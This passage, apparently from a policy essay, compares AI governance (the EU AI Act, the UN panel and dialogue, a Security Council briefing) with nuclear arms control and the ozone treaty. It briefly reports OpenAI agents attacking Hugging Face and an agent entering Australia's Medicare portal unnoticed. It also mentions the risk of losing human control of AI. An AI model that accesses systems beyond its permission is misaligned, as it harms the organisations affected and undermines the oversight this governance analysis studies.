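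The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was true, but industry had also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and warned that the rules would make Europe lose its place in the AI race. The race thus influenced a government that was not among the leaders, through companies afraid of falling further behind. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that bears most directly on transformative AI, still took effect on schedule.

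American objections have been louder. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and in December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law on platforms, from entering the United States. Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. As with Australia's plans, any rule about leading models would fall mainly on American companies, even if it were neutral and good.

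Beijing has argued with Brussels far more about tariffs on electric cars than about the AI Act, and it has required labels on AI-generated content at home since September 2025. Chinese companies have been less willing to accept European rules. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Removal from app stores is the indirect route that Goldsmith described after the Yahoo case, but it could not stop Italians from downloading DeepSeek's published weights.

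### Do EU rules spread?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in a large, rich market has to meet its standards, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company sells the European version everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. A de jure effect follows when other governments copy the law, sometimes because their own exporters already comply and want their domestic rivals to do the same. Besides a large market, the Brussels effect requires a regulator with expertise and the will to be strict, customers who can't move away, and a product that is hard to split into versions.

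Privacy law is the usual evidence for the effect. When the EU's data protection rules came into force in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in them to customers worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law that year. For AI, the best evidence of copying is South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, which puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems much as the EU does on high-risk ones. Colorado passed a similar act in 2024 and then postponed it. A Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

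Bradford's last condition is hard to meet for AI because a company can easily make a model available in one country and not in another. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU some of its models that handle images, citing uncertainty about the rules, and released them elsewhere. In that case, Europe got fewer products, and its standards did not spread to other countries.

Training, however, happens once for all markets. A developer that removes copyrighted books from its training data to comply with EU rules removes them for users everywhere, and people outside the EU can also read a published summary of the data or benefit from a safety test done before release. Labels on AI-generated images are also hard to confine to Europe, because a picture generated in Texas may be seen in Paris an hour later. More than 180 organisations have signed the Commission's code on labelling, according to Help Net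 Security. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest on what developers do before release and weakest on which products they offer in each market.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected a de facto effect mainly in large American companies' high-risk systems. The Omnibus has now delayed the rules for those systems. If the EU is no longer sure of a rule, other governments have less reason to copy it.

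The effect also depends on companies wanting to stay. The EU can keep a model out of Europe but cannot make anyone offer one there, and its threat to exclude a model weakens as European hospitals and companies come to rely on it. They felt some of the effects of exclusion in June, when Washington imposed it.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's capabilities and risks, and the dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others to discuss AI. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy. It has no laboratory or right of inspection, so it depends on what researchers and companies publish.

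The 40 members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel serve in a personal capacity for three years, from 12 February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

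The United States had asked for the recorded vote. According to AP (2026), the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that bodies open to the influence of authoritarian governments should not have authority over AI. The panel has no authority over anything, so her objection would make more sense as a warning about what such bodies might become. China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

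The panel finished a preliminary report in about three months and published it a week before the first Dialogue. In it, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. In September, days before world leaders met in New York, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. So within two months of the companies' disclosures, governments without their own AI experts had an account of the attack from scientists who worked for neither the US government nor OpenAI. This is probably the panel's most useful service, though the information originally came from those involved.

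More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog. The Dialogue had a far wider membership than the G7 and included countries that no other AI forum had invited. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release for the opening, reports over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

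That difference will probably shape much of what the UN does about AI, since most of its members put access first and have no leading developer to regulate. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, said in Geneva that poorer countries lacked the means to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety or write standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He presented open-source models and Chinese training programmes as part of the answer. Poorer countries may well want both, and China gains customers and friends by supplying them.

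Money for the UN's work on AI is scarce. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that a proposed UN fund for AI would have to wait until the next session and that it was too early to discuss figures.

### What consensus does to the text

Much UN work runs on consensus, meaning a text passes if nobody objects strongly enough to demand a vote. Anything that one large group dislikes therefore tends to drop out. In Geneva, for example, according to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks together with China, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 at the UN earlier that year, asked in its own statement for AI grounded in international human rights law. It could use this language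 alone but apparently not on behalf of the bloc.

Human rights divide the UN's members, and the Dialogue's participants also said little about which body should keep AI from threatening peace. They could agree on access, which is the one recurring theme that might produce commitments, according to EJIL: Talk!. Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*.

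The alternative is to vote, and in November Russia put forward a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of civilian AI and supported the panel and the Dialogue. An Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian agency TASS counted 42 abstentions, in a report relayed by 72news.ru, which adds that China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The European Union, which had backed the panel in February, voted with the United States. EU members objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and prejudged another UN negotiation. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the next Dialogue, due in May 2027.

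The draft still needed the full Assembly's approval in December. Even if it passes, the UN has lost the consensus of August 2025, when no government opposed the creation of the two bodies. Fifteen months later, fewer than half the members voted for a resolution supporting them. A majority in the Assembly can pass a text but cannot make the countries with the AI companies carry it out.

### The Security Council

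The Security Council is the only part of the UN that can bind every member state. It has fifteen members, and the five permanent ones (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto a decision. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the rotating presidency, convened a briefing on AI and international security. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes knowledge for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get, and therefore falls within the Council's job of keeping the peace.

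Four outsiders spoke. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, then adding common tests and a way to verify commitments. Altman wanted common standards and quick reporting of incidents. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, without which governments cannot compare reports. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to hand over full records of what their agents had done, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His company had been the victim, and his proposal would burden the other two companies most.

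The US representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, who accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Fu asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting. Two months later, Russia put its own resolution to a divided vote.

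Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to let a UN body inspect its laboratories, although their positions sound opposed. China gives up little by supporting the panel and the Dialogue, because they have no power over its companies. Rejecting them hurts the United States diplomatically and leaves it with the same freedom. Only a proposal for a UN body with inspectors would really test China's position.

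The Council took no action that day because briefings end without a decision, but it has acted on a related danger before. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to outlaw helping terrorists and other private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Part of Amodei's first proposal could build on this resolution, since the laws it requires may already cover a company that knowingly lets its model help such a group get these weapons. But the resolution relies on national laws and courts, and some governments have barely carried it out.

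### What size bought

The EU has more reach than its members could have had separately. Denmark could not make OpenAI explain how it secures its models. The Commission can, but only because developers would be very reluctant to lose access to the EU market. The UN includes nearly every government but has no authority over developers. Altman and Amodei chose to accept invitations to speak in New York, and nothing they said there bound them.

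The EU's rules reach widely, but they take years to make and enforce. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Enforcement began more than five years after the proposal. The UN published its panel's first report less than a year after creating the panel, but it was fast because it left out the hard questions. The UN can also make binding rules quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted a resolution obliging all states to freeze terrorists' money. But no permanent member wanted to protect the attackers, whereas two permanent members are home to most of the leading AI companies.

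The EU and the UN have different claims to legitimacy. Europeans elect a parliament that can amend and reject EU law. In the Council of the EU, where governments vote, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, so a government can be outvoted under rules it has accepted. Kenyans and Indians have no vote in either body, though a European law may change their online services. Their countries do vote in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote regardless of its size or how its government came to power. The UN's choice of partners is also odd. Stokel-Walker reports that a commission on AI it launched in July includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE but nobody from civil society, and critics protested in an open letter.

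The EU and the UN both depend on states for enforcement, but the EU's members agreed in advance to provide it. If a company refuses to pay a fine from the Commission, the EU's treaties make the decision enforceable through the courts of any member state where the company has assets, and that state's bailiffs would collect the money. The Commission does not have to ask for the members' consent each time. The UN has no such standing consent, and it would need an AI company's home state to vote for a binding order on that company, or at least abstain.

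## Nuclear weapons: the failed plan of 1946 and the agreements that followed crises

In 1946, the UN's first year of work, its members discussed giving an international authority control of every uranium mine and enrichment plant in the world. The discussion reflected a belief, common after Hiroshima, that the atomic bomb had made the state obsolete.

### The state without its shell

The best-known version of that belief came from John Herz, a legal scholar who had left Nazi Germany and become a political scientist in the United States. Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, wrote that the meaning and function of the "sovereign" nation-state had become doubtful. He thought states owed their authority largely to the protection they gave. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains that Herz pictured each state as having a "hard shell" of defended territory. Herz borrowed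 the philosopher Leibniz's idea that a ruler was sovereign if he could force his subjects to obey and no superior could force him. Gunpowder had ended the independence of castles by making their walls useless. Blockades, propaganda and bombers later cracked the shells of states, and nuclear weapons bypassed them, so a government could still threaten to retaliate but could no longer keep an attack out.

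Ten years earlier, supporters of world government had argued that if states could no longer protect people separately, an authority above them would have to. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, counts Albert Einstein among these supporters. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives backed a resolution to make turning the UN into a world federation an aim of American foreign policy. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, finds that ideas of this kind dominated the debate about the bomb until about 1960, partly because many people expected a nuclear war soon unless world politics changed. The movement shrank when no such war came.

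Herz (1968), in *The Territorial State Revisited*, took back much of his 1957 argument. According to Stirk, he called it somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality". Long-range missiles, for example, had made American and Soviet bases in other countries less necessary. The number of states was also growing, and UN membership rose from 82 at the end of 1957 to 126 at the end of 1968. People who had just won their own state were unlikely to want it abolished. But Herz doubted that the recovery would last, and he thought the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a larger unit. If he was right, the failure of states to protect people from a technology does not mean that anything else can.

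### A government nobody could leave

The main objection to a world authority is that it might become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant made this objection in 1795, when he preferred a federation of free states to a single power over all of them. Global Governance Forum's *Immanuel Kant* quotes his reasons. Laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. People persecuted by a world government would also have no other country to flee to, and no foreign army could defeat a dictator as the Allies did in 1945. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* adds that creating such a government might do more harm than the government later prevented. It could take a war to bring in the last unwilling states.

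The American political scientist Daniel Deudney shares the fear of tyranny but thinks power can be bound without a world state. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security means avoiding two extremes, anarchy and hierarchy. He calls the arrangement between them negarchy, in which members restrain one another through divided powers and binding rules, as the American states did in their early union. States became centralised and heavily armed because they had foreign enemies. A body covering the whole world would have none, so it could do without the army and the strong ruler. He suggests town rules as a model, since building codes and zoning laws stop people from storing dynamite at home without giving the council power over the rest of their lives. He also points out that nuclear arsenals have already made states more secretive and less answerable to voters, so freedom is also at risk without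 a world government.

Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that such a body could do its job. To rid the world of nuclear weapons, it would have to find hidden bombs and disarm governments that refused to give them up, which would take more force than any member had. Craig therefore thinks that only a true world state, with a monopoly on these weapons, would solve the problem. He also argues that the country supplying most of the inspectors and soldiers would be in charge of Deudney's version, whatever the treaty said. That country would be the United States, and Russia and China would refuse to join.

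Craig's objection is strongest against complete disarmament, where a few hidden bombs could be decisive. Two countries that keep thousands of bombs can tolerate a little cheating. This explains much of why the ambitious plan of 1946 failed while the more modest agreements of the 1960s succeeded.

### A plan to own the uranium

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants. They were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority in Tennessee, and included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March. The consultants wrote that they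 had begun by trying to design a system of inspection and had concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

Their reasons were partly technical. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve nearly the same steps, so a country could promise not to build bombs and still own almost everything it needed to build them. Inspectors could not recognise a factory that used a principle unknown to them. A single plant for enriching uranium would also need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters, keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and see industrial secrets. Americans would dislike this as much as anyone. The work would be dreary, so good scientists would not want it. Fear that another government was cheating would give each one a reason to cheat first.

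The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. They thought this was feasible because the problem had "definable boundaries". Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, a similar metal, is useful only to someone who already has uranium. They noted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

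An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the uranium mines, run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium, and do its own research on explosives to keep up with new ways of making them. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine, under the Authority's licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because an enrichment plant in national hands would break the rules whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that no government could get far ahead of the others by seizing those on its soil. The consultants relied on early warning and left out punishment. A seizure would be obvious, and other governments would have time to respond, if necessary by arming themselves.

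The United States would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages, and could go on making bombs until some unspecified stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten the five years another industrial country would need to build a bomb by up to a year. By the end, the United States would have lost nearly all of its lead. In a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants answered that it would lose its monopoly anyway, and that the plan would only make this happen sooner.

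### Who goes first, and who can veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous activity. But he also wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

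American officials knew the Soviet Union had started a bomb project, and Stalin was aware that they knew. In Craig's reading, Stalin would therefore have seen the plan as inviting the Security Council to act against him without a Soviet veto. Acheson thought the veto clause had little practical value, because a great power caught building bombs would not submit to a vote. The other governments would have to decide whether to go to war with it, regardless of the veto.

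Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. All countries would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In June 1947 the Soviet Union accepted some international inspection, with periodic visits to mines and plants and special investigations of countries suspected of breaking the treaty, but governments would have kept their own plants.

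Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan of 1946, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then relied on Stalin's assurance that he was not building any. If either arrangement had collapsed halfway, the side that had gone first would have been at a disadvantage. The United States had only about nine bombs, but its navy tested two more at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

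The Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto, and the Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Craig thinks the plan never had a chance. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945 and would not have accepted an authority full of Americans. Truman's advisers, shaken by the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, would not give up the bomb if the Soviet Union might build one secretly. The American military chiefs considered even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating too weak. The American historian Barton Bernstein had similarly argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other demanded.

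Other historians look for the lost chance before 1946. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and they refused. Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) treats that refusal as a turning point. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. Historians disagree partly because some ask whether Stalin could have accepted Baruch's offer, which few now believe, while others ask whether an earlier and friendlier offer might have slowed the arms race. The second question is harder to settle because the archives cannot show how Stalin would have answered a proposal he never received.

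### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after almost two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to Deudney, records released since then show that the two countries came much closer to using nuclear weapons than people had thought, and that luck played a large part in the outcome. For example, Washington did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons.

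Both leaders had also found it hard to communicate with each other. A long message that Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came for them on a bicycle.

On 20 June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line, which was working by the end of August. The "hotline" carried typed messages because a leader is less likely to misread a text than a hurried telephone call through an interpreter. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and the line gave neither an advantage over the other, so concern about relative gains was no obstacle. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is similarly modest.

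The test ban took more bargaining. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing one since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union to check suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped the question and left underground tests out of the ban, since each country could detect tests in the air, in space and under water with its own instruments. They finished the text in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

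The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to agree to the 1963 test ban treaty, but they were also under pressure over fallout. Tests had been spreading it for more than a decade, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. Deudney notes that historians widely see public alarm about this as a catalyst for the treaty. The slow crisis over fallout had thus prepared voters for an agreement that the Cuban crisis made urgent for their leaders. The treaty dealt much better with fallout than with the arms race. The Soviet Union and the United States each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

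Later American and Soviet treaties also limited things that each side could check. Deudney points out that they mostly restricted missiles and long-range aircraft rather than warheads. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a warhead is stored inside a building.

### The unequal bargain

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Both rivals wanted to prevent this, and Moscow was especially anxious to keep the bomb from West Germany. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in July 1968, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All the others promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna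 in 1957. In return they get help with nuclear energy and a promise, with no deadline, that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India objected to the division and never joined, but about 190 countries have. Only nine countries have the bomb today.

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements to look for missing material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. But governments or their companies own the plants, the arrangement the American consultants rejected in 1946.

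The consultants' fears came true in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider rights of access. North Korea, caught misreporting its plutonium, left the treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Yet many countries that could have built bombs have not. Inspection is part of the reason, and so is American power. Countries under American protection had less need of a bomb, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their projects. The treaty is unequal, and it has held partly because its most powerful members could reward countries that kept it and threaten those that did not.

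Agreements between the two biggest nuclear powers have lasted less well. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the one banning medium-range missiles in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in the last remaining treaty on long-range weapons in 2023. Deudney blames governments for letting the agreements go, not the idea of arms control. He also writes that after the Cold War the danger seemed to recede and people became less concerned about it. If he is right, agreements that governments make out of fear need some other reason to last.

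### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms, and Sweden asked Moscow about the source. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. On 26 September, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and another on emergency help. The notification treaty took effect a month later.

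Chatham House says that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding rules of this kind, and attributes the change to the obvious danger to people in many countries and to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate. Governments could also build on voluntary guidelines about what to report, which experts had worked on after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and the IAEA had published in 1985. In the summer of 1986, another group drafted the two treaties in only four weeks. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for just over a year, had already called for an international warning system in a television address in May. His government had been caught hiding the Chernobyl accident and had more to gain from supporting the notification treaty than from resisting it.

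The treaty also requires very little. If an accident at a nuclear site, even one run by a private company, could send dangerous radiation across a border, the government has to warn the IAEA and the countries that may be affected, and tell them when and where it happened and what is known about it. But the government decides whether the danger is serious enough to report. There are no inspectors or penalties, and warning of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The treaty does not cover how to build a safe reactor or who pays for the damage, and the Soviet Union paid no compensation to farmers abroad whose crops and animals were contaminated. A separate convention on reactor safety was not adopted until 1994, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing one another's reports.

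A similar treaty for AI would have obliged the US government to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, but only once officials knew of it, and no American law required OpenAI to tell them. Countries would have to make their companies report incidents before they could promise to warn each other. Reactor accidents are also easier to detect from abroad, because radiation spreads. After Chernobyl, a government that hid a large accident could expect its neighbours to find out within days, so it lost little by promising to report one. Australia did not notice OpenAI's agent in its portal and learned of it from the company twelve weeks later. Because other countries may not detect an AI incident themselves, a promise to warn them would be more useful than it is for reactor accidents, but also easier to break.

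### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some of the 1946 report applies to AI with few changes. The consultants wrote that inspectors must do their own research and know as much as the people they inspect. That is hard for regulators who oversee AI laboratories and are short of staff and computing power. The consultants also faced a technology whose peaceful and military uses are hard to separate, as AI's are.

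The consultants in 1946 could base their controls on uranium. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a bomb needs a certain amount of it, but they can't weigh a model, and copying one leaves the original in place. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and proposals modelled on nuclear control tend to start with them. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, however, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A limit that stops a dangerous model this year may not stop it in three years. The raw material for AI could gradually become as common as clay, a situation the consultants were glad not to face with nuclear weapons.

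Washington and Moscow also had a fairly good idea of what a bomb could do and, later, of how many missiles the other side had. Rendall and colleagues argue that tests of AI are so imprecise that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. That makes it harder to judge whether a deal is fair. But unlike a bomb, an AI system could act on its own. Rendall and colleagues worry that people could lose control of AI systems in a race, which would harm the leading country as well as its rival. To that extent, AI resembles Chernobyl more than the Cuban crisis. Rivals can agree to prevent accidents without first settling which of them should be stronger.

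Ownership may be the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and most of the secrets, so Truman could offer to hand them over. In the test ban, three governments agreed to restrict something only governments did. The leading AI models in the United States belong to companies, which sell access to them to hospitals, banks and schools. A president who wanted to repeat Truman's offer would first have to seize or buy the models.

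## Ozone and climate: what slow crises do to cooperation

Governments have joined before to restrict a product that private companies owned and sold. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer over many decades. Although the crisis was slow, nearly all production of CFCs has stopped.

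### From a warning to a treaty

As the law professor Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs in most of these sprays. European governments thought the science was speculative and feared job losses. Britain, home to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, led the resistance to restrictions.

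In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The World Trade Organization describes it as a framework treaty, under which members share research and may agree on specific limits later. It did not require cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a steep fall in the ozone over Antarctica, which Sunstein puts at 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. Satellite images showed the depleted area, soon called the ozone hole, and by 1987 it was as large as the United States.

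Sunstein thinks the vividness of the ozone hole played a significant role in changing the politics of the talks, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates had set it aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The dates suggest that the discovery mattered most after the first deal, when it helped governments strengthen the treaty. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were to blame, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. In 1990 the members agreed to end production by 2000, and they later moved the date to 1996.

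### How the rules made joining pay

Sunstein's main argument is that the United States did not face a collective action problem over ozone, because cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for it even if no other country had done so. American officials estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and that controls would cost far less than the harm they prevented.

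American companies also had reasons to agree. They already faced limits at home, and by 1986 they had made good progress on substitutes they could sell. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty so that its competitors could not keep making CFCs in countries outside it.

Most other countries had less to gain, but the treaty gave them reasons to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members and, in time, products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers. According to Duncan Brack, who studied these trade rules, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to get more countries to join or to stop factories from moving abroad. A country outside the treaty could escape the restrictions by showing that it had made the same cuts, whereas American chip controls offer Chinese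 companies no similar exemption.

Poorer countries got more time and money. The amended treaty, reproduced in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lets a developing country delay the cuts by ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled gases per person. In 1990, members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have put more than $4 billion into the fund since then. They share control of it with the recipients, because a contested decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group.

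The same voting rule applies to deeper cuts in gases the treaty already covers. A decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after notice is given. Governments have given up a little sovereignty over this narrow subject, much as EU members have over a wide range of subjects. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment that each government must ratify. The latest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers a family of substitutes that turned out to warm the climate. According to Chatham House, it used a text that American officials had drafted years earlier.

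Every member of the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2022 the scientists who review it expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 researchers reported evidence of cheating: emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Much of the increase was later traced to eastern China using air samples from South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Anyone with the right instruments could check the air without China's permission, but checking a data centre would require the host country's permission.

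### Why climate agreements have done less

Climate diplomacy began in a similar way. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no binding limits. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that summer against joining any such agreement, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, which was going to miss its target, pulled out in 2011.

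The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided that fight by letting each government write its own pledge and revise it every five years, with no penalty for missing it. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, and to 1.5°C if possible. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Most other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement, perhaps partly because a government that dislikes its pledge can miss it.

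The UN Environment Programme reported in November 2025 that the world had emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, about 50 per cent more than in 1990. For a good chance of staying below 2°C, emissions in 2035 would have to be about 35 per cent lower than in 2019. Existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fulfilling every pledge would lead to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the forecast under existing policies was between 3 and 3.5°C.

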